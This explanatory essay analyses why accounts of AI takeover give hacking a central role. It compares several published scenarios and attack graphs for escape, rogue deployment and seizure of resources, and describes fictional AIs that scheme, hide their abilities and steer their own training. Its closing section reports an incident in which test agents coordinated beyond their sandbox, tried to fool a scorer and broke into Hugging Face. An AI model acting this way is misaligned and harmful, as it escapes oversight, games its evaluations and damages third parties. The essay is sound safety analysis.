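# Why AI takeover arguments give hacking a central place

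## The takeover argument and the place of hacking in it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control against human wishes and humans can no longer take it back. Philosophers, AI researchers and some heads of AI companies treat it as one way advanced AI could cause human disempowerment. This would be a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, and it could happen suddenly or gradually.

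Many accounts of AI takeover start with hacking. The AI finds weaknesses in computer systems, breaks in, keeps its access and acts through the machines it has reached. Skill at this is called cyber capability, and each unauthorised entry is called an intrusion. The argument for giving hacking this role rests on a chain of premises, and a reader can doubt each one separately. Accepting them all does not settle whether hacking would be necessary for a takeover, sufficient for one, or only helpful.

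### What counts as a takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems themselves seize power, but people could also lose power through AI in other ways. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales mentions that a group of humans could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or that AI could make the world too complex for people to understand and steer. Bales also separates AI empowerment from human disempowerment, since the first does not automatically cause the second, and he distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to get food and shelter and to build good lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation, and much of the writing on takeover is about this form. Bales concludes that the most radical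 forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative.

Official reports more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when getting control back is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that the report's 2025 edition divided such scenarios into passive and active ones. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or face competitive pressure. In active scenarios, AI systems work around human oversight or against it. Hacking belongs to the active kind, but delegation can also end in takeover if AI systems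 keep power that people later want back.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses two terms for the most extreme outcomes. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. This threshold matters for hacking because a cyberattack could do terrible damage and still leave humans in charge of the recovery.

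### What an AI would lack at the start

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called the model weights. Whoever has that file and enough hardware can run the model. Takeover arguments mostly concern AI agents, models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer or a browser. At first, an agent runs on machines that usually belong to its developer or a cloud company, and the owner can switch it off.

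Bales gives the usual reason for expecting some agents to want more than this. Some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek more of both. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Other writers set motive aside and ask whether a takeover attempt could succeed. Holden Karnofsky does this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, where success means that humans could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

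An AI that attempted a takeover would first need compute, the hardware and running time used to train and run AI. Each copy of a model uses compute, so the supply limits how many copies can work at once. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a number equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The AI would also need money to rent servers, buy equipment and pay people.

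Secrecy matters in the early stages because, if most of the servers are in a few places, people who see an attempt coming can shut those places down. In the longer run, the AI would need somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters" on property that human allies rent or buy, or on a company's own servers, where the AIs pretend to do ordinary work while pursuing their plans. Researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for copies of an AI that run without the permission or oversight of the people responsible for it.

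Finally, the AIs would need a way to act in the physical world. Software cannot guard a building or assemble a robot, so it depends on machines it can operate or people who will act for it. For readers who doubt that anything without a body could be dangerous, Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison makes the worry easier to grasp, but it assumes the AIs already have large numbers and the ability to coordinate, which they would first have to acquire.

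Hacking could supply most of these needs. Bostrom's book describes six "superpowers", abilities in which an AI would substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity, and gives uses for each. An AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. But it could also use social manipulation to escape and economic productivity to make money, so Bostrom's scheme already contains substitutes for hacking.

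In *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, Morgan S (2026) borrows a diagram from computer security that shows how an attacker can use one foothold to gain others. In this version, a small rogue deployment inside an AI company grows into a larger one. Internet access then leads to money, more compute, secret scientific information and hidden access to infrastructure for later use.

### The argument in seven premises

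Written out in full, the case for putting hacking at the centre runs as follows.

1. AI agents act natively in software. They already read code, write it and operate computers, and need no body or laboratory to do so.
2. They may become superhuman at hacking early, before they master other dangerous skills.
3. Their hacking scales without skilled people. A human group has to recruit experts, while an AI can run more copies of itself. Many agents that share information and divide work among themselves form a swarm.
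4. Their hacking can go untraced for long enough. Attribution, the work of establishing who is behind a cyberattack, is slow and uncertain.
5. Access to networks yields compute, money and freedom from shutdown.
6. These gains convert into physical power. Conversion here means turning control of computers into control of people, machines, territory or weapons.
7. No other route to takeover is as easy.

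An AI system that satisfied the first four premises would resemble what some analysts call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), a system that can run long cyber campaigns without continuous human oversight.

Premises 1 to 6 form a chain, so they can be improbable together even if each one is plausible. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

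The early premises have more evidence behind them than the later ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, the systems of that time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in the summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months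 a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an event would largely confirm premises 1 to 5 but leave premise 6 open, because a swarm that controlled a great many computers would not necessarily control territory, factories or people.

Premise 6 also faces an older objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In a review of Bostrom's book, he denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to humans as an elephant is to mice, which it does not rule despite its much larger brain. Applied to hacking, the objection is that complete access to the world's computers gives an intruder only as much power over everything else as those computers have.

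### Necessary, sufficient or convenient

Philosophers distinguish conditions that something cannot do without from conditions that guarantee it. In the examples of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, water and oxygen are necessary for human life, and birth within the sound of the Bow Bells is by tradition both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. Three claims about hacking follow the same pattern:

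- Hacking is necessary for takeover if every route to takeover passes through it.
- Hacking is sufficient if it alone completes at least one route.
- Hacking is convenient if it only makes a route cheaper, faster or likelier.

Even if all seven premises are true, they do not show that hacking is necessary for a takeover. Premise 7 ranks hacking first among the routes, but hacking would be necessary only if no other route existed, which is a much stronger claim. Whether hacking is sufficient depends on how one reads premise 6. It would be sufficient if an AI could turn network access into physical power by hacking alone, perhaps by operating machines that are already online, but not if the AI also had to persuade people to build and guard things for it.

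A single complete route to takeover without hacking would refute the claim that hacking is necessary, and Sotala gives several candidates. An AI's creators might release it voluntarily or put it in charge of a major corporation. They might do this for profit, under competitive pressure, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they trust the system too much. An AI could also remain formally confined as a company's adviser but run the company in practice, because its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by going against it. Someone who thinks hacking is necessary can reply that these routes are conceivable but unrealistic. The disagreement is then about how likely a route has to be before it counts, which is a matter of evidence rather than definition.

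The need for hacking also depends on where the AI starts. Morgan S separates an AI's cognitive capabilities from its physical affordances, meaning the equipment people have already connected it to. Hacking might be superfluous for an AI in charge of a large robot army, which would have little left to do besides disabling its own off switch. It might be close to necessary for an AI on closely guarded servers, which would first have to get out, by an intrusion or with somebody's help.

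### A toy example with three routes

Simple arithmetic shows how the three claims come apart. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that three routes to takeover are open: hacking, with a 10% chance of success; persuasion, with 5%; and delegated power, in which people hand control to AI systems and cannot get it back, also with 5%. Suppose too that the routes are independent, so that success or failure on one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all three fail:

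1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.188, or about 19%.

Now remove hacking, as if every computer in the world had become perfectly secure:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or about 10%.

Hacking is the largest single route in this example, and closing it roughly halves the risk. It is not necessary for takeover, because a risk of about 10% remains without it. It is sufficient only because the example assumes a route that hacking completes alone. Sotala prefers arguments of the form "A or B or C" because of the same arithmetic. The details of any one scenario are easy to criticise, but refuting that scenario does not refute the others.

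Independence is the weakest assumption in the example, partly because the routes share causes. A very capable AI with bad goals and careless overseers would have a better chance on all three. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such an AI arises, its chances on the three routes are then 50%, 25% and 25%, and no takeover occurs otherwise. Each route's overall chance is unchanged, but the successes now overlap more often, so the total chance of takeover falls to about 14%.

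One route can also make another easier. Karnofsky expects AIs to combine methods, for instance by deceiving a company until they have recruited human allies and then using those allies to gain military resources. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) notes that an AI that had gained power gradually could later find a way to make itself far more powerful. If an AI uses money stolen by hacking to pay the people it persuades, better computer security also weakens the persuasion route. But an AI that could not hack might put more effort into persuasion and do better at it. The table gives an invented example of each effect.

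| Assumption | Chance of takeover with hacking | Chance with hacking removed |
|---|---|---|
| The routes are independent | 19% | 10% |
| The routes share one cause | 14% | 9% |
| Without hacking, the other two routes fall to 2.5% each | 19% | 5% |
| Without hacking, the other two routes rise to 8% each | 19% | 15% |

Depending on the assumption, perfect computer security removes between about a fifth and about three quarters of the risk. Hacking would be necessary only if the last column were zero, which happens only if persuasion and delegated power both fail completely without hacking.

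## How much weight published takeover accounts give to hacking

In the toy example, the importance of hacking depended on how well an AI could do without it. Writers on AI takeover disagree about this, often without discussing it. This section compares their accounts by asking four questions. Does hacking appear? If so, does the AI use it to escape the developer's control, gather resources, disable opponents or acquire weapons? What else does the takeover depend on? Could the takeover still succeed if nobody could break into a computer?

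The last question needs a rule, because a determined reader can find a way to fix almost any account. Here, an account survives if the AI can still get from the beginning to the end without hacking, by means that its author names. An account that survives may still be unlikely, since it may depend on something more doubtful than hacking.

### Accounts that barely need hacking

The oldest of these accounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), involves no hacking. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that a year of thought takes it about 31 seconds. Waiting for human hands and ordinary machines would waste this speed, so he expects the AI to look for "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the physical world on a large scale and at its own pace.

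In Yudkowsky's example, the AI first works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes. It emails orders to commercial laboratories, and someone it has paid, blackmailed or fooled mixes the deliveries. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that can rearrange matter atom by atom and copy itself. Yudkowsky suggests that this might take about a week, or some 19,500 years of the AI's own thinking time. After that, the AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

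Hacking appears in this pathway only as a comparison. Yudkowsky expects an AI to combine its abilities in the physical world the way an intruder can combine several small weaknesses in a computer system to gain complete control of it. The pathway would work the same without hacking, at least once it had begun. It assumes that the AI can already send email and pay a laboratory, and an AI on closely guarded servers might be able to do neither. It also depends heavily on a kind of nanotechnology that nobody had built. Yudkowsky did not offer the details as a forecast. He warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, and he thought he might find a better way himself if he had thousands of years to reflect. Readers who accept his argument have reason to expect some fast route, but not one through computer networks in particular.

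*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), includes far more hacking. It follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. OpenBrain trains a series of models to speed up its own research. Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a by-product of training in coding and web browsing. In January 2027 the company's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Agent-2 does not escape, and the team cannot tell from its tests whether it would try.

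In *AI 2027*, humans carry out the intrusion that changes the plot. Chinese spies and government hackers steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work at once, and American officials are most interested in its use for cyberwarfare. The United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that China stays close to parity as a result, and that the arms race gives both countries a motive to cut corners on safety.

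In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI that turns against its makers has little need to break in anywhere. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research inside OpenBrain at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the human staff can barely follow their work. Agent-4 is the first model in the series willing to scheme against the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain and the government ignore the warning signs, and a later model, Agent-5, gains power as an adviser. According to the blog post *ai 2027 is a scenario not a prediction*, Agent-5 manipulates the political system while advising top officials and arranges a fake peace treaty with the Chinese side.

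If nobody in this scenario could hack, OpenBrain could still hand its research to Agent-4, and officials could still take Agent-5's advice. But the weights would not be stolen, and there would be less reason to hurry. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind by August 2027, partly because of the theft. With a longer lead, OpenBrain's managers might have taken more time to consider their doubts about Agent-4. Hacking therefore makes this takeover more likely by intensifying the rivalry between two governments, but the AI gains its power because people rely on it.

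### Hacking as one means among several

Bostrom's list of superpowers puts hacking on a level with five other skills. His takeover scenario puts some of them in order. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, the scenario has four phases:

1. Researchers build a seed AI, an early system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself.
2. The AI does most of the improving, and its abilities rise very fast in an intelligence explosion.
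3. It plans in secret, pretends to be well disposed and escapes from human control if it has to.
4. It carries out the plan openly.

In Bostrom's scenario, hacking can help the AI escape in the third phase. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, adds that the AI could also hijack military robots by hacking. An AI that only matched the best human hackers would not have a hacking superpower in Bostrom's sense, but it may use the second phase to acquire any superpowers it lacks. Skill at improving AI therefore has to come first, and hacking skill can follow from it. Bostrom also allows the AI to talk its way out of confinement and earn its money, so his scenario still works without hacking, though it would be much harder to sustain without self-improvement.

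The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives hacking a similar rank but assumes less about the AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers what would happen if people had already deployed AI systems that sought power against their wishes. These systems need not surpass humans at everything, improve themselves or belong to a single project. He lists eleven factors that would affect the systems' success: capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, compute, financial resources, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, technology development, coordination and destructive capacity.

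Hacking would make it easier for such a system to gain compute, steal money and information, and take over automated infrastructure. Carlsmith adds in passing that the system "need not be" skilled at it. Even a skilled hacker would have to beat the defences of its time, which other AI systems might help to run. He also says an AI could instead buy, rent or manufacture compute, invest, sell goods and services, or pay, persuade or threaten people. Its main route to power could be largely peaceful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises in a closely related form. Its examples of tasks that bring significant power include scientific research, strategy in business, war and politics, engineering, and persuasion or manipulation, but not hacking.

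Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain how an AI could gain power without hacking. In it, scientists create chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and devise winning strategies for politicians, companies and armies. People would be under strong pressure to use these abilities, because anyone who refused would lose to competitors who used them. As more people did so, the chimpanzees would have more opportunities to take power for themselves.

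Hacking matters more in Carlsmith's account once people try to stop the AI. If a laboratory notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the system down. If the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers around the world, getting rid of it might be very difficult. But hacking could also undermine a takeover attempt by provoking a response. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure in incidents that people manage to contain, and these could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. An AI that gained influence through useful work would give people less reason to react.

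In Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, the role of hacking depends on how many AIs people have already made. By default, he expects companies to run huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy, and some may operate vehicles, robots and military drones. In his story, these AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, much as a population may hold off revolting until it thinks it can win. Karnofsky refers readers to Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* for more detail on this kind of scenario.

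AIs in that position already have a great deal of compute and access, so hacking comes later and they have alternatives to it. They could exploit security holes in a company's servers to fake ordinary work, but human allies could also rent servers for them. Near the end, they might infiltrate computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. They might instead build overwhelming amounts of military equipment or develop extremely powerful weapons. Worldwide infiltration is the ending in these accounts that comes closest to completing a takeover by hacking alone, but Karnofsky gives it little detail. He thinks AIs might be able to seize human weapons if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs meant to help those people.

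Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their story about Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic, this time includes an intrusion. AI in Context made a 40-minute video version, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the relevant passages and explains what the video changed.

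Sable gains its first advantage by thinking about a set of mathematical problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 of the processors that run AI models. Galvanic has trained it not to escape, but Sable's reasoning drifts into something like a new language, and a safeguard that should have raised an alarm fails. Galvanic will also use Sable's answers to train it further, so Sable deliberately repeats certain thoughts to strengthen them in its future versions. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but holds back because a proof would draw attention.

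Later, while Galvanic is making a smaller model, Sable-mini, copies of Sable break into the company and replace the new model's weights with ones they have chosen. This intrusion gives Sable control over a successor, a use of hacking that Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists leave out. Sable then builds an obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the final stage, in which the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so people have to turn to the AI for cures.

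The video's makers left Sable-mini out to keep the story simple, which suggests that the plot doesn't need the break-in at Galvanic. This isn't conclusive, because in their version Sable retrains itself directly, and Galvanic would presumably have tried to prevent that too. Still, the book's story depends far more on concealment and biology than on the break-in, and Yudkowsky and Soares present that story as only one possible scenario.

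### Hacking as the opening move

Karnofsky's essay also describes a second version of the takeover, which begins with hacking. In this version, people are cautious and restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. Anyone who can buy or rent a lot of computing power can then create many AIs, which can earn the money for more. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts to make money. Soon its allies, who might look like an investment firm to an outsider, are renting all the hardware it needs.

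Karnofsky considers a single AI in many ways more dangerous than a world full of AIs, because it would face little competition for server space. If he is right, limiting the number of AIs makes computer security more important. Without hacking, the AI would have to persuade somebody to rent its first extra servers. Karnofsky does list recruiting allies as a way to get servers, so his scenario could still work, but the AI would have to win its first ally while its makers were still watching it.

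Morgan S also puts hacking first. Given how well AI systems can already hack, Morgan S thinks it safe to assume that the small rogue deployment at the start of the attack graph can grow into a larger one undetected. The other gains in the graph depend on this step. As a sign that money would be easy to get, Morgan S cites a 2026 theft in which North Korea took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency. The theft shows that hackers can steal such sums, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could do so and stay hidden, because a small rogue deployment, unlike a government, might not survive being caught.

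Morgan S guesses that the AI's best way to complete a takeover is a new pathogen that could incapacitate humanity, rather than hacking. The AI would need biological knowledge and a way to act in the physical world. It could persuade a few carefully chosen people to do the work, at some risk of discovery, or hack into machinery that can be programmed to do it.

With an attack graph, we can test more exactly whether a takeover account survives without hacking, by deleting every arrow that depends on an intrusion and checking whether a path still leads from the start to the end. In this graph, the physical work remains possible because persuasion can replace the hacked machinery. The weak point is the first arrow. Morgan S names no other way for the small deployment to become a large one, so without hacking the AI stays small and within its developer's reach.

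Morgan S accepts that some AIs could skip these steps. A wildly superintelligent AI could probably build nanotechnology, as in Yudkowsky's chapter. An AI that could improve itself and keep its successors loyal to its goals would need no other ability for a takeover. Developers might also connect an AI to biological laboratories or weapons from the start. Hacking is therefore a bottleneck only for an AI that is not overwhelmingly capable and has not received this kind of access.

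### Lists of capabilities

Some researchers have tried to list dangerous abilities instead of telling stories about them. Shevlane and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, name nine capabilities that tests of AI models should look for:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
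- situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in
- self-proliferation, the ability to spread copies of itself.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists cyber-offence as one of nine dangerous capabilities and defines it partly as the ability to discover vulnerabilities in hardware, software or data. The categories overlap. Weapons acquisition, for instance, includes gaining access to existing weapons systems, which an AI might do by hacking. Hacking could therefore help with more things than its single entry suggests.

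PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two organisations that warn of extinction risk from AI, built the website *TakeOverBench* based on this list. It tracks AI models' scores on all nine capabilities except deception, and assigns capabilities to four takeover scenarios. Two include cyber-offence. In one, an AI gains access to weapons of mass destruction or the systems that control them. In the other, an AI influences people and institutions on a large scale. Both also include situational awareness, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation.

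The remaining scenarios don't require cyber-offence. An AI that takes over by improving itself needs only skill at AI development. AIs that already hold powerful positions and collude need long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. Agent-5 uses much the same skills in its rise in *AI 2027*.

The assignments are a rough guide to where hacking matters, because they do not distinguish capabilities a scenario requires from those that merely help. An AI that took over by persuasion might use hacking to reach more people, but it might also manage with the access its users had given it. The self-improvement scenario ends when the AI has capabilities beyond human control. Bostrom's third phase begins at about that point, so the AI might still have to hack to get resources afterwards.

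PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledge that such scenarios have received little serious academic attention and that nobody knows exactly how capable an AI would have to be to carry them out. Their measurements are loose. For example, a full score on their scale for how long a task AI can complete first meant succeeding half the time on tasks that take a human expert 8 hours. They raised the figure to 40 hours in January 2026, after a commenter objected that 8 hours of autonomy would not be enough for takeover.

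### The accounts compared

| Account | Where hacking appears | What else carries the story | In a world without hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | Only as a comparison | Protein design, a human helper, nanotechnology | Survives, if the AI can already use email |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Escape, money, seizure of military robots | Self-improvement, planning, manipulation | Survives |
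| Carlsmith | Resources, infrastructure, resistance to shutdown | Useful work, money, persuasion, technology | Survives, but people can stop the AI more easily |
| Karnofsky, with many AIs | Faked work on company servers, disabling of opponents | Numbers, human allies, robots, weapons | Survives |
| Karnofsky, with few AIs | The first step, to run more copies | Human allies, trading profits, rented servers | Survives only if the AI can win an ally before it gets out |
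| *AI 2027* | Mainly theft of model weights by a state | Automated research, influence over officials | Survives, with less pressure to hurry |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book | Control of a successor model | Concealment, influence on training, an engineered virus | Probably survives |
| *TakeOverBench* | Two scenarios of four | Persuasion, weapons, self-improvement, collusion | Two scenarios are unaffected |
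| Morgan S | The first step, then resources and perhaps machinery | Biology, persuasion | Fails at the first step, unless the AI is vastly capable or starts with physical access |

In Morgan S's account, the takeover begins with hacking, as it does in Karnofsky's when there are few AIs. When there are many, Karnofsky treats hacking as one means among several, as do Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky's 2008 pathway requires very little hacking, and the AI that takes power in *AI 2027* also needs very little.

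The weight given to hacking depends mostly on what each author assumes about the AI. An AI that can invent nanotechnology has better tools than hacking, and one that already runs a company's research or advises a government has fewer systems left to break into. Hacking carries the most weight in accounts of AIs that are very good with computers but not overwhelmingly capable in general, and that start out few in number or under guard. These accounts are also the closest to the systems of 2026. Morgan S's graph starts from the small rogue deployments that METR judged plausible early that year.

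None of these writers claims that hacking is necessary for every takeover, and it comes close to being sufficient only in Karnofsky's scenario of worldwide infiltration. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they did not work independently. Carlsmith based his list partly on Bostrom's superpowers, Karnofsky summarized the same superpowers, and both thanked Shulman for discussing their work.

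The first steps of the takeover pathway have changed more across these accounts than the last ones. Yudkowsky left hacking out of his pathway in 2008, and Carlsmith still treated skill at hacking as optional in 2022. By late 2026, Morgan S could assume AI had that skill because of what AI systems had already done. The last steps still depend on biology, as they did in 2008, but they now involve a pathogen instead of Yudkowsky's protein machines.

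## Why AI agents act more easily on networks than in the physical world

Many accounts of AI takeover begin on a network partly because of agents' hacking skill, but a more basic reason is Premise 1, that AI agents act natively in software. "Act natively in software" covers four separate facts about agents, some of which help with hacking more than others.

### Four meanings of "native to software"

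An agent is software, so anyone who has its model weights can copy it exactly. Unlike a burglar, who has to leave the building, an agent that breaks into a suitable computer could in principle leave a copy of itself running there. This helps the agent survive shutdown and multiply, but it does not make it any better at breaking in. The copy also needs a machine that can run it, and an agent might break into a million household computers without finding one that can.

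Agents also perceive and act through text. When an agent types a command, the computer returns more text, which the agent can read directly. A robot needs cameras, motors and some way to cope when a cup slips from its grip. An agent can therefore take most steps of an intrusion directly if its developer has connected it to the right tools, though without tools it can only answer questions. Human hackers also type commands and read the output, so working through text gives an agent no advantage over them.

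Developers train models on a lot of code, which makes agents familiar with how programs work and how they fail. Because code is text, models can learn from the programs themselves. The training material also includes plenty of writing about plumbing, but reading does not teach anyone how tight a joint should feel. General knowledge of code does not include the layout of a particular company's private systems, so an agent still has to discover that as it works.

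An action on a network takes almost no time or material to repeat. A failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and perhaps a week, whereas a failed command usually changes nothing. This suits hacking, since an intruder can try many approaches and needs only one to work. But repeated failures can alert a defender, and some mistakes in software are permanent.

### A population on another planet

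In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky compares AIs to skilled people on another planet who can attack Earth only through the internet. Their population is comparable in size to Earth's and growing fast. Karnofsky argues that if people on Earth should worry about them, they should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies comes from a rough calculation based on work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 of them a second. "Human-level" here means able to do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. The computing power used for training could then supply

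10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. That would keep roughly 300 million copies busy for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, reserves included.

The thought experiment gives good reason to think that a mind without a body could be dangerous. People already earn a living, manage staff and commit fraud without meeting anyone in person. Karnofsky's AIs could trade on financial markets, recruit allies and operate robots remotely. But most of these activities need no hacking, so the thought experiment is better evidence that internet access is powerful than that hacking is the best way to use it.

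The analogy is weakest on shutdown. People on another planet have their own food and power stations, which nobody on Earth can shut off, whereas AIs run in data centres that humans own and can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would first have to set up a safe headquarters.

In other ways, the analogy may understate the danger from AIs. Earth would presumably distrust a hostile planet and might cut the connection, while companies run AI agents on their own systems and give them passwords. A signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive, but an agent can run in the same building as its target.

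The analogy also assumes that the copies would coordinate, but copies with separate jobs might have no reason to work together. In July 2026, however, a large group of agents coordinated without any human telling them to, though their aim was much smaller than a takeover.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could hack. Each task requires an agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the specified weakness does not give access to the flag. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that this is true of around 30 to 40% of the tasks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

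From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each had a command line in a sandbox, an environment intended to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could all install software from a shared server. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages on this server and asked for ideas there. Within three hours, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack that followed were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

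There had been an earlier message board like this one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the practice to May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. In early July, OpenAI unintentionally wiped the resulting board while repairing the server, then resumed its tests. The people in charge of the repair had not understood what the messages meant.

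Within an hour, one agent on the new board suggested how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that the method worked. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts, the records of their actions, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have handed in their calculated flags and received full marks.

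Hundreds of agents worked on this. Some tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, while others tried to falsify their transcripts or find out how the scorer worked. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the effort and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. One of them agreed to a test that might permanently crash its environment, and it never reported back. The group had lost one agent out of hundreds, and others posted warnings not to repeat the test.

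The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for more information about the scorer in its records. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. About 700 agents took part in total.

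The agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from the first unit to administrator access across several computer clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

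Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Scientific American reported that they broke in to get hidden answers to the test. The investigators told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so the two motives were hard to separate.

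Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but very few held back. They were more cautious in at least one case that involved a person. An agent discovered that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and asked the board for consent to write politely to the owner of a dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents still carried on with the break-in, though one case cannot establish a general preference.

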